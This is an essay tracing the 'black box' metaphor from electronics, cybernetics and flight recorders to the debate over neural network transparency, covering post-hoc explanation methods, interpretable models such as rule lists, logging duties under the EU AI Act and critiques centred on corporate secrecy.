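# The "black box" metaphor for neural networks and the transparency debate

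## Where the term came from: electronics, cybernetics and flight recorders

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a value, called its activation, for a given input, and a number called a weight fixes how strongly one neuron affects another. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the program's outputs on a large stock of examples come close to the desired ones. People call such programs "black boxes", usually to complain that nobody can tell how they reach their outputs. But the phrase has several meanings, and speakers shift between them. It can mean a housing for electronic equipment, a system that somebody studies only through its inputs and outputs, the crash-proof recorder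 in an aircraft, or a thing that nobody understands. An engineer who treats a device as a black box may understand it well, and crash investigators search for an aircraft's black box because they can learn from it.

The arithmetic inside a neural network is elementary. A neuron takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on that reach it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b (which training also sets), and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule replaces negative sums with zero:

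activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and a constant of 0, the activation is max(0, 3 − 2) = 1. Anyone can check this step, but large models have billions of weights, and checking the steps one by one does not explain why the model produced its output.

### Black housings

Early electronic equipment often came in black metal cases, and the phrase began as a plain description of them. *black box* (2020), an entry on the word-history site Wordorigins, collects dated examples. The oldest is from a 1932 article in the magazine *Astronautics* about USS Utah, a battleship that the US Navy had converted into a remote-controlled target in 1931. The article described "a little black box" with typewriter-like keys, aboard the destroyer that directed the crewless ship. Pressing a single key made the battleship turn, lay a smoke screen or sound its siren. In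 1936 American newspapers used the phrase for a wheeled bombing-practice station, in which a lens in the roof projected an image of the approaching aircraft onto a chart. The scorer worked inside the station, so its workings were not hidden. A year later a Mississippi paper used the phrase for a police radio transmitter.

The phrase predates the Second World War, but none of these writers seems to have meant it as a technical term. A 1943 newspaper story about the B-17 bomber comes closer to the modern connotation. It credited the accuracy of the turret guns to "a small black box packed with intricate machinery" and presented the device as a secret that reporters had only just seen. According to *black box*, such equipment was painted black and was also "black" in the sense that its users did not understand the insides. This plausibly explains how one meaning grew out of the other, though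 the evidence is only a handful of quotations.

A more dramatic origin story begins in the autumn of 1940, when Sir Henry Tizard led a British scientific mission to the United States. The mission carried the cavity magnetron, the device that made powerful short-wave radar possible, in what Brittain (1985), in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, calls "a famous black tin trunk". The historian Philipp von Hilgers has suggested that this sealed case was the original black box. Geitz, Vater and Zimmer-Merkle (2020), in *Black Boxes*, report the suggestion but call it only one story among others. They find it more plausible that the name comes from "Black's box", after Harold S. Black, the Bell Laboratories engineer behind a feedback amplifier of 1934. Neither story can explain the 1932 article. At most, one of them might explain how a phrase already in use came to mean a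 sealed unit that people know by its function, and Geitz and colleagues leave open whether the black box was first a thing or a concept. The wartime radar laboratory at MIT, which housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases, probably did more than the trunk to spread the phrase among engineers.

### Networks with terminals

Engineers had the idea of a black box before they had the name. Peterson (1948), in *Equivalent Circuits of Linear Active Four-Terminal Networks*, traces the idea to a 1911 proof by G. A. Campbell about electrical networks without amplifiers that have one pair of input terminals and one pair of output terminals. Campbell showed that any such network, however complicated, is externally equivalent to a very simple one with its elements laid out like a letter T or Π. At a given frequency, nobody measuring at the terminals could tell the two apart.

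In 1921 the German engineer Franz Breisig described electrical networks entirely by the equations that relate the voltages and currents at their terminals. Between 1926 and 1941 the mathematician Wilhelm Cauer worked in the other direction, developing methods for finding circuits that produce the external behaviour an engineer wants. Many circuits can produce the same behaviour, so engineers can choose among them on cost and convenience. *Life and Work of Wilhelm Cauer* (Cauer, Mathis and Pauli, 2000) recounts his career.

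By 1949 the name had joined the idea. Ryder and Kircher (1949), in *Some Circuit Aspects of the Transistor*, set out to tell circuit designers how to use Bell Laboratories' new invention, and proposed to regard it "as a black box" that electrical measurements on its terminals would describe. For small signals, two equations are enough:

v₁ = Z₁₁i₁ + Z₁₂i₂

v₂ = Z₂₁i₁ + Z₂₂i₂

Here v₁ and i₁ are the voltage and current at the input, and v₂ and i₂ are those at the output. An engineer can measure each Z. Z₂₁, for instance, is the output voltage per unit of input current when nothing draws current from the output. Ryder and Kircher give Z₁₁, Z₁₂, Z₂₁ and Z₂₂ as 530, 290, 34,000 and 19,000 ohms for the average transistor of the type then in production. A designer could use those four values to work out the gain of a low-frequency amplifier without knowing any semiconductor physics.

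Ryder and Kircher write that the operation of the transistor was "reasonably well understood", but they set the physics aside because calculating performance from it required many numbers that were hard to obtain. They joked that the physical details had nonetheless "sneaked in the back door". Any number of imaginary circuits fit the same four measurements, and the most convenient was the one whose parts best matched real regions of the transistor.

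### Ashby's sealed box

The idea spread from electronics to cybernetics, which its founder Norbert Wiener defined as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) describes how cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s adopted a concept that electronic engineers had already described, and changed it as they applied it to brains and other complex systems. At first they had the concept without the name. In a 1942 letter, Wiener wrote of specifying what an instrument does between four terminals before considering what is in the box. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby seems to have got the problem directly from Wiener. The index to Ashby's journal, at ashby.info (1951), dates the first consideration of the "problem of the black box" to 20 January, the day the two men met.

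Five years later, Ashby (1956) devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* to the problem. An engineer has a sealed box with input and output terminals, may apply any voltages or shocks to it, and must deduce what is inside. Ashby says the problem sometimes arose literally, when a secret, sealed bombsight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it.

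The investigator first chooses what to count as input and output, because any real object has endless possibilities for both, and then keeps a dated record, which Ashby calls a protocol. In his example, the box has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the investigator does nothing and the box hums steadily; at 11.19 the investigator flips a switch and the pitch doubles; at 11.20 the investigator accidentally presses a button marked "!" and the box warms by 20°C. When nobody knows anything about the box, throwing dice to choose the next input is as defensible as any other method.

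With a long enough record, the investigator sorts it. For each combination of input and output state, what came next? If the same combination always led to the same successor, the box behaves like a determinate machine, and the record shrinks to a table. Ashby works through a run of 17 observations on a box with two inputs, α and β, and four output states, f, g, h and j:

| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
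|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

The blank in the table can never be filled, because state g occurs only at the start of the record and no entry leads back to it. Ashby calls such states inaccessible and gives the example of an investigator who tests a new kind of enemy mine and sets it off. If the same combination leads sometimes to one state and sometimes to another, the investigator can look for a variable missing from the record or settle for predicting averages. A chemist looking for such a variable might discover that traces of chloride matter.

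The table sums up what the box did. Ashby writes that, for given inputs and outputs, all knowledge of the box comes from re-coding the protocol: "all that, and nothing more". The table does not identify the mechanism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown that indefinitely many networks of relays can produce any given behaviour. Ashby adds an example of two machines with no parts in common. In one, a rotating axle drives a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. The other is an electrical circuit with an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. If the components have the right values and the middle of each machine is covered, even an infinite series of tests cannot distinguish them.

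A smaller example shows the same thing with neurons. Suppose a box has two switches, A and B, each set to 0 or 1, and a dial that reads 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. The box could contain a network that compares the switches using two neurons, p = max(0, A − B) and q = max(0, B − A), and shows p + q on the dial. It could instead contain a network that counts how many switches are on, using neurons r = max(0, A + B) and s = max(0, A + B − 1), and shows r − 2s.

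| A | B | Dial, either network | Comparing network: p, q | Counting network: r, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

An experimenter outside the box sees only the first three columns and can't learn which network is inside, however often they flip the switches. Someone who can read the activations can tell by checking them once with both switches on. The difference also matters in practice if the box ever receives an input outside the table. If switch A had a third setting, 2, then with B at 0 the comparing network would show 2 and the counting network would show 0. The experimenter could not have predicted which number would appear, even with perfect knowledge of the box's past behaviour.

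Ashby thought this problem applied to all objects, not just sealed equipment. The forces that hold a bicycle's metal together are hidden, even though every link is visible and we think we can see how it works. A child learns to ride without knowing about those forces. Real objects, on this view, "are in fact all Black Boxes". The label then describes an observer's interaction with an object, and two observers can disagree about the same machine without either being wrong because, in Ashby's terms, they are talking about different systems. Ashby imagines one observer who can see a certain inner part of a machine and another who cannot. The first predicts the machine's behavior from its present state and denies that it has a memory, while the second can predict it only by recalling earlier inputs and insists that it has one.

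The view that everything is a black box is consistent, but it makes the phrase less useful as a criticism. On this view, calling a neural network a black box adds no information until the speaker says who is observing it and what that person can see.

### Wiener's white boxes

Wiener gave his own definition in 1961, in a preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (first published in 1948). Geitz and colleagues point out that the term occurs nowhere else in the book. In the preface, Wiener admits that the term's usage is "not very well determined" before defining it. A black box is a piece of apparatus that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input, but "for which we do not necessarily have any information of the structure" behind that operation. A white box is a similar apparatus built to a definite structural plan to secure a relation between input and output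 chosen beforehand.

Wiener used the two terms to describe a method of copying an unknown device. Engineers had a good method for linear devices, where the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each. They fed in pure tones and observed the output. This method fails for devices such as voltage limiters, in which signals interact. Wiener instead proposed feeding in random noise, which arises naturally in electronics because a current consists of separate electrons and therefore fluctuates.

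The same noise goes into the black box and into a set of white boxes W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on, each of which computes a known mathematical function of the noise. Write y(t) for the output of the black box at time t and Wₖ(t) for the output of the white box Wₖ. The aim is to express the unknown output as a mixture of known ones:

y(t) ≈ c₁W₁(t) + c₂W₂(t) + c₃W₃(t) + …

Wiener chose functions that are orthonormal: the product of two different white boxes' outputs averages to 0, and the square of any one output averages to 1. This makes the coefficients easy to find. Multiply both sides by Wₖ(t) and take the average, and every term on the right vanishes except the one with cₖ:

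cₖ = average of y(t) · Wₖ(t)

If the black box computed 3W₁ − 2W₂, the average of its output multiplied by W₁'s output would be 3 · 1 − 2 · 0 = 3, the correct coefficient for W₁. In principle, the average is taken over all possible noise signals, but by a theorem, an engineer can (with probability 1) get the same result by running a single signal for a long time. The hardware needed is a multiplier and a condenser, which does the averaging by accumulating charge. Even with a limited number of white boxes, the mixture is the best imitation they can produce, as measured by mean squared error.

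Wiener writes that nobody has to set the coefficients by hand, because each white box can use feedback to adjust itself to its proper level. When the whole assembly is connected to a black box and fed the same noise, it will form itself into a working equivalent of the black box, "even though its internal structure may be vastly different". He describes methods of this kind as "working in, or learning".

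This is recognisably an ancestor of neural network training. Both methods show a machine inputs, compare its output with a target, and adjust numbers until the error is small. But in Wiener's terms, the learning machine was the white box and the system it learned from was the black box.

A trained neural network is a black box in Wiener's sense to a customer who sends it questions over the internet and gets answers back. It hardly seems to be one to the company that trained it, which has a complete description of its structure, down to the last weight. But the network does not fit the white-box definition comfortably either, because its designers planned the layers and the training procedure without deciding beforehand what the output should be for every input or what each neuron would do.

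The self-adjusting assembly seems to fail the same test, since it takes its input-output relation from the black box and not from a designer, which suggests that Wiener was already stretching the term. But each of his components had a known function before the learning started, so a coefficient of 3 on W₁ means three times a function an engineer can write down, whereas a weight of 3 between two neurons in the middle of a network has no such meaning in advance. Researchers who now call a model a white box mean only that they can inspect its weights and activations, which is a weaker condition than Wiener's.

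### The recorder

Flight recorders got the name "black box" from their housings. By the time recorders were common, people in aviation had for years been calling any boxed electronic device a black box, whatever its colour. Recorders are orange so that searchers can find them. *black box* gives an early example from the New York *Daily News* of 10 January 1961. On 16 December 1960 a United Air Lines DC-8 had collided with a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation over Staten Island, killing 134 people by the newspaper's count. The reporters wrote that "the little black box" had spoken "its long-awaited piece". The DC-8's recorder showed that a few seconds before the crash the jet was flying almost 300 miles an hour too fast, and 3,700 feet higher than its pilot thought.

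The flight-recorder sense of "black box" is close to the reverse of the others. A flight recorder is made for investigators to open so that they can find out what another machine did, whereas a bombsight that nobody may open hides its own workings. Engineers understand the recorder itself completely. People who propose fitting AI systems with black boxes are using the term in this sense and asking for more information.

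A flight recorder's data, however, is very like Ashby's protocol, a series of readings with times attached. It can show that an aircraft was flying too fast without showing why. Even a cockpit recording can need interpretation. Cabinet (2002) describes a dispute over a pilot's last words, which American investigators translated as "I rely on God" in an account that pointed to suicide. Others thought he was putting his fate in God's hands after a problem with the aircraft that the recorder had not captured.

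## How neural networks came to be called black boxes, and what people demanded

An early use of "black box" in connection with neurons was nearly the reverse of today's, applying the phrase to individual neurons rather than the network. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed treating the elements of an organism or machine as "black boxes" that give definite responses to definite stimuli. Taking the elements for granted left him free to study what larger systems made of them could do.

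The complaint about whole networks makes more sense when they are compared with earlier AI programs called expert systems, which worked from rules that people had written down. In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) give the example of MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs and could answer questions about its own reasoning, whereas a neural network had no rules to display. In *Human Issues in the use of Pattern Recognition Techniques*, Dix (October 1991) discussed neural networks that vet credit applications and warned that the technical problems were far easier than the human ones.

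The modern wording was in use by March 1994. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, wrote that networks "appear as black boxes" because they cannot explain how they get from an input to an output, and called this a drawback for real-world applications. Baron doesn't present the phrase as new, so it had probably been in use for a while.

Researchers responded by trying to extract rules from trained networks. Baron describes a medical network by Stephen Gallant with layers for symptoms, diseases and treatments, in which each unit is true, false or unknown. Suppose a unit is true, and four true inputs with weights 6, 3, 2 and 1 all contributed to that result. Gallant's procedure adds inputs to a rule, largest weight first, until their total weight exceeds that of the inputs left out. The 6 alone does not exceed 3 + 2 + 1, but 6 + 3 exceeds 2 + 1, so the rule is "if the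 first two inputs are true, conclude true". The other two inputs could not have reversed the result. Doctors judged the rules reasonable, though the method produced a very large number of them and some were irrelevant.

Craven and Shavlik took the outsider's route with an algorithm called TREPAN, which sends queries to a network and builds a decision tree that imitates the answers. By then there was enough work of this kind to survey. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, called the black-box charge one of the major criticisms of the technology and offered a translation of networks into fuzzy rules (rules whose conditions can be partly true)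 that was supposed to end it. It did not, and eight years later Kolman and Margaliot (2005) published a paper entitled *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*

### Nothing hidden

The charge is odd in one respect, because the owner of a network can print out every number in it. The counting network described earlier, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, is fully visible and still takes some work to understand. Call the switches x₁ and x₂ and the neurons h₁ and h₂:

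h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The design becomes clear after a minute's thought. h₁ counts the switches that are on, h₂ is active only when both are on, and the −2 then cancels the count. But neither neuron stands for "exactly one", and nobody could guess the purpose of the −2 by looking at it alone.

The weights here are also suspiciously tidy. If we multiply everything going into h₁ by 0.37, its activation shrinks by the same factor, and dividing its outgoing weight by 0.37 makes up for this. Doing the same to h₂ with a factor of 1.9 gives:

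h₁ = max(0, 0.37x₁ + 0.37x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 1.9x₁ + 1.9x₂ − 1.9)

output = 2.70h₁ − 1.05h₂

Apart from rounding, this network computes exactly the same thing, and it looks much more like what training produces.

The arithmetic stays this simple when a network has billions of weights. The main difficulty is working out what the numbers mean, although reading them would also be slow. A billion weights, read aloud at one per second, would take almost 32 years. We know what the inputs to h₁ mean because they are switches, but a neuron deep inside a large network takes its inputs from thousands of other neurons whose meaning is also unknown. Demichelis (2024) writes in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that there is no knowing what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456. A complete table of the network's behaviour is also impractical, because even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has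 about 10²³⁶ possible settings, compared with four for two switches.

### Who needs to know what

Whether all this makes a network opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things the person could cite to explain what the system did. They could be weights or facts about the world, such as an applicant's income.

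Zednik works through the example of a system that estimates the risk of lending to somebody:

| Person | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Bank teller | What to enter, and in what format |
| Employee who decides on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Applicant | Which facts about them affected the result |
| Past customer whose records trained the system | What personal data the training set contains |
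| Regulator | Whether the system links foreign birth to high risk |
| Engineer | Which internal variables to change to correct a fault |

Only the engineer clearly has to look inside. The applicant and the regulator mostly want to know what the system has learned about the world, which Zednik calls "looking out". In an old and probably apocryphal story, a network was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones, using photographs in which all the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. A commander would have needed to know that the network had learned to detect the weather, and a list of its weights would have been little use for that.

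The distinction between inspecting a system's internals and testing its outputs is less clear than it appears in the table. A regulator can alter the birthplace on an application and see whether the score changes, without looking inside the system. But the system might penalise foreign birth only for applicants with a certain postcode and job, and an outsider could easily miss that.

### Explain the box

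People who called neural networks black boxes demanded, among other things, explanations of their outputs. These explanations are usually post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has run, without changing the model. LIME, a popular method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by blanking out patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The patches with the largest weights in the sum form the explanation.

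We can try a miniature version on the two switches. Take the input with only x₁ on, where the network's output is 1. Give this input an influence of 1, the two inputs that differ by one switch an influence of 1/4 each, and the remaining input 1/16. The sum that fits best is:

output ≈ 0.32 + 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂

So x₁ counts in favour and x₂ counts against. This describes the network well near the input being explained, where turning x₁ off or x₂ on does change the output to 0, but it describes the network as a whole badly. With only x₂ on, the formula gives −0.28 and the network gives 1. The explanation also depends on how much influence the method gives each input. If all four have equal influence, the best fit to the same network is a constant 0.5, which suggests that neither switch matters, even though the two together determine the output completely.

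Such methods can still catch faults. Demichelis describes how an image classifier can learn to equate snowy landscapes with wolves, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. An explanation that highlights the snow reveals the problem. But *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, though one is for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the first might think the network had a sensible reason for its answer.

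An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different information. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that the score might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, the explanation "you scored highly because you are black" would fit the outputs but misdescribe the calculation. Anyone who wants to fix the score needs to know which information it uses.

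### Replace the box

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly. She reasons that if an explanation always matched what the model computes, it would itself be a complete and understandable model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

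One can resist the second half of the dilemma. Demichelis compares explanations to maps, which are useful because they leave things out. People rely on imperfect maps every day, but it helps to know roughly where the errors are, and users of post-hoc explanations usually don't. The dilemma is strongest when a readable model is equally accurate, because there is then little reason to accept an unreliable explanation.

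For COMPAS, one seems to be available. Angelino and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of people misclassified + 0.005 × number of rules

An extra rule therefore has to correct at least 0.5% of the cases, or about 31 people in a training set of 6,217. The algorithm also proves that no other list built from the same candidate conditions scores better. A typical result was:

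1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Across ten test sets, such rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, while COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions, was right 66.0% of the time. Results varied by almost two percentage points from one test set to another, so the two methods were about equally accurate. Both accuracy rates were low, since 46% of the people did face a new charge and predicting "no" for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time. A readable model can also be unfair. Both methods wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones, although anybody can see from the rule list that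 age and prior offences are responsible.

The comparison between COMPAS and CORELS is weaker evidence about neural networks than its fame suggests. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. It is opaque because it is a trade secret. Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS against eight other algorithms and found no significant differences in accuracy, but none of the eight was a neural network.

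Newer studies compare accuracy and readability directly, mostly on tabular data, where each column is a meaningful quantity such as age or blood pressure. Many of them test generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each column, so a person can inspect each column's effect separately. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

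An additive model called the explainable boosting machine has done especially well. In a test on 40 datasets, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) gives it an average score of 0.9188, against 0.9174 and 0.9168 for two standard opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Two more compact models trailed by about 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points, so the simplicity that makes a four-line list easy to read may still reduce accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports 0.8430 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.8432 for a neural network on its screening task. The explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while a large pre-trained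 model for tables took about 19 minutes to reach 0.8440.

*XNNTab* (2025), however, describes a neural network, modified to make it partly readable, that beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. Choosing a readable model can also take some trial and error. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found a clear ranking for predicting quantities but none for yes-or-no predictions. Methods that search for very small models also took much longer to train.

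Rudin added that readability can raise accuracy over the course of a project. In work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms on a fixed dataset changed performance by 1% at most. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved performance much more.

So for tabular data, I'd want a bank or court to show that it had tried an interpretable model before it bought an opaque one. Rudin similarly proposes banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring disclosure of how well interpretable models perform. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, relays the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's case for a similar law. Kayser-Bril says the obstacle is that nobody will pay for a few conditions they can apply in their head.

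The demand applies much less to images and language. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Nobody has a list of rules that can translate a novel or write software as well as a large language model, so a law that applied only where an equally good interpretable alternative exists would not cover those models.

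### Record the box

A different demand was for a device like an aircraft's flight recorder. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry a device that continuously records what their sensors detect and relevant parts of their internal state. After an accident, investigators could then work out what the robot had detected and done, instead of relying on witnesses or the manufacturer.

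The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a related duty. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit, must build them to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. These rules have yet to take effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

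In principle, a neural network's log can be more useful than an aircraft's because it can let investigators repeat what happened. If a bank has kept the exact input, the model version and any random numbers the model used, an investigator can rerun the decision, then change one detail and run it again. This is impossible with a crashed flight, or with a log that contains only times and scores. The Act leaves much of a log's content open and sets a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data.

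### Medicine and human minds

Some philosophers think these demands are excessive, especially the demand for explanation. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. But they had good evidence that both drugs worked, and London thinks a diagnostic model should likewise be shown to be accurate before anyone asks for an explanation of its output. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019) adds that clinicians already depend on machines they don't really understand, such as MRI scanners. It also quotes unconvinced physicians, who ask why patients should trust a treatment if their doctor cannot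 say what led to the diagnosis.

Grote (2023) replies more specifically that evidence about a drug carries over to new settings in a way that evidence about a model does not. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's input depends on local equipment and habits. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of the images, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's lungs. Such a model could pass a test at one hospital and fail at the next. London's position can still hold if each hospital tests the model on its own patients and repeats the test whenever the equipment changes. That is a lot of work, and an explanation that drew attention to the word "portable" might have taken less.

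John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people apply a double standard when they demand more explanation from an algorithm than from a person. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons, which may not be what led to the decision, and nobody asks what the judge's neurons were doing. Zednik replies that such critics overlook how many different people deal with a system. The kind of reasons a judge gives might satisfy an applicant, but an engineer who has to repair the model needs to know which variables to change.

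I think Zerilli and colleagues are right that an applicant has no general claim to an account of a model's weights. But a somewhat stricter standard for machines seems fair, partly because the standard is easier to meet with a machine. A bank can run the same application through a model a thousand times and change only the birthplace, which it can't do with a loan officer. The bank also has more reason to check a model, because a prejudiced officer affects the customers of one branch, while a faulty model can turn down the same kind of applicant at every branch.

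## The objection that the opacity lies in secrecy and institutions

Several critics say that people who call AI a black box are blaming the software for things companies do, such as keeping their methods secret or refusing to answer for the results. They think unequal access to a model matters more than anything inside the network. A bank, for example, can run an application through its model as often as it likes, but the applicant it turned down has no access to the model.

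The legal scholar Frank Pasquale put secrecy at the centre of *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit reports, search engines and finance. The title plays on two meanings, an aircraft's recorder and a mysterious system whose inputs and outputs we can see although "we cannot tell how one becomes the other". Pasquale thinks people now live with both, since companies record in detail what their customers buy, read and owe, but say little about how they use these records. Locks and passwords keep some information hidden, and the law obliges people to keep other information secret. A company that has to disclose something can also bury it, for instance by giving an investigator 30 million pages.

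Secrecy can make a system opaque even if it isn't a neural network, and the COMPAS reoffending score apparently isn't one. A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS score when sentencing him, and in 2016 Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula he was not allowed to see. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but required future scores to come with written warnings, including one that the formula is a trade secret.

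### One refusal, different obstacles

Secrecy is only one of three obstacles that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The others are a lack of technical training and the scale at which machine learning works.

A bank may know that it rejected an applicant because of a missed phone bill, but decline to say so in case other people learn to game the score. The remedy is a law that requires the bank to disclose the reason to the applicant or, if the bank has secrets worth protecting, to an auditor.

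If the bank hands over its code instead, an applicant who can't read code needs education or help from someone who can explain it. The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a complex formula would not count as one.

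The applicant might also bring a skilled programmer, who reads everything and finds a large neural network that combines thousands of details of the applicant's payment history. Burrell illustrates this obstacle with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A person would describe a 7 as a horizontal bar and a slanting line, but the network does not divide the job into steps like these. Disclosure and programming lessons don't remove this obstacle. The bank could use a simpler model, as Rudin recommends. Regulators could also keep such networks out of lending, or test their decisions for fairness without trying to follow the reasoning.

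Burrell's scheme is useful because people often propose a remedy for one obstacle as if it would remove the others. A law requiring banks to publish their code would not reduce the opacity that comes from scale. If a court keeps a four-line rule list secret, the list is as opaque to a defendant as any neural network.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), doubted that disclosure would achieve much even where it is possible. People can see inside a system without understanding it, and what an inspector sees may soon be out of date if the owners keep changing the system. Even understanding a system doesn't make anyone accountable for it. An applicant may learn exactly why the bank refused the loan and still have nobody to appeal to. Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system, at the people, institutions and rules that connect its parts, than inside it.

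The Loomis case supports them up to a point. The warnings covered the secrecy and some studies that had questioned whether COMPAS treated minority defendants fairly, but left judges free to use the score. However, those studies depended on access to data about real defendants. Disclosure may not be enough to hold an institution to account, but it seems to be a necessary first step.

### Known parts and hidden politics

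More recent critics object to the metaphor itself. In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) address fellow humanities scholars, for whom "AI models are black boxes" has become a truism. They reply that a deployed AI system rarely consists of a single neural network and always has predecessors. Developers build each model on earlier designs and often reuse all or part of an old model in a new system. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, processed its users' prompts with a component that OpenAI had trained earlier for another purpose.

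If a chatbot refuses to answer a question, the refusal could come from the language model, from instructions the company added to the conversation, or from a separate filter that blocks certain words. An outsider trying to explain the refusal would see the same response in each case. Someone with a diagram of the system would know to check each of these sources, and could perhaps find the answer in a list of banned words.

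Offert and Dhaliwal also ask who gains from the black-box story. They borrow Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for a situation in which critics need alarming technology to criticise and companies are happy for their products to sound powerful. Explainable AI, the field that produces post-hoc explanations, also depends on the story because it offers tools for opening the box. Offert and Dhaliwal quote IBM's claim, on its web page about explainable AI, that even the engineers who create an algorithm cannot explain what is happening inside it.

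A motive for making a claim is poor evidence that the claim is false. Offert and Dhaliwal have a better argument about the story's effect on research. They argue that scholars who believe only inputs and outputs are available tend to type in a prompt, get a silly answer and draw conclusions about AI in general. Critics often pointed out, for example, that image generators drew hands with too many fingers, until newer models stopped doing it. Because a system can answer the same prompt differently each time, researchers need many samples and some knowledge of how it was built.

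In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, the philosophers Longo and Kudina (2026) think the metaphor combines a diagnosis of ignorance, that nobody knows how the algorithm works, with a political complaint, that this ignorance prevents public scrutiny. In their view, the combination makes "the algorithm" look like a self-contained object with its politics hidden inside, so opening it seems to be the political remedy. They compare this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks to see the university. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the way the buildings and people belong together.

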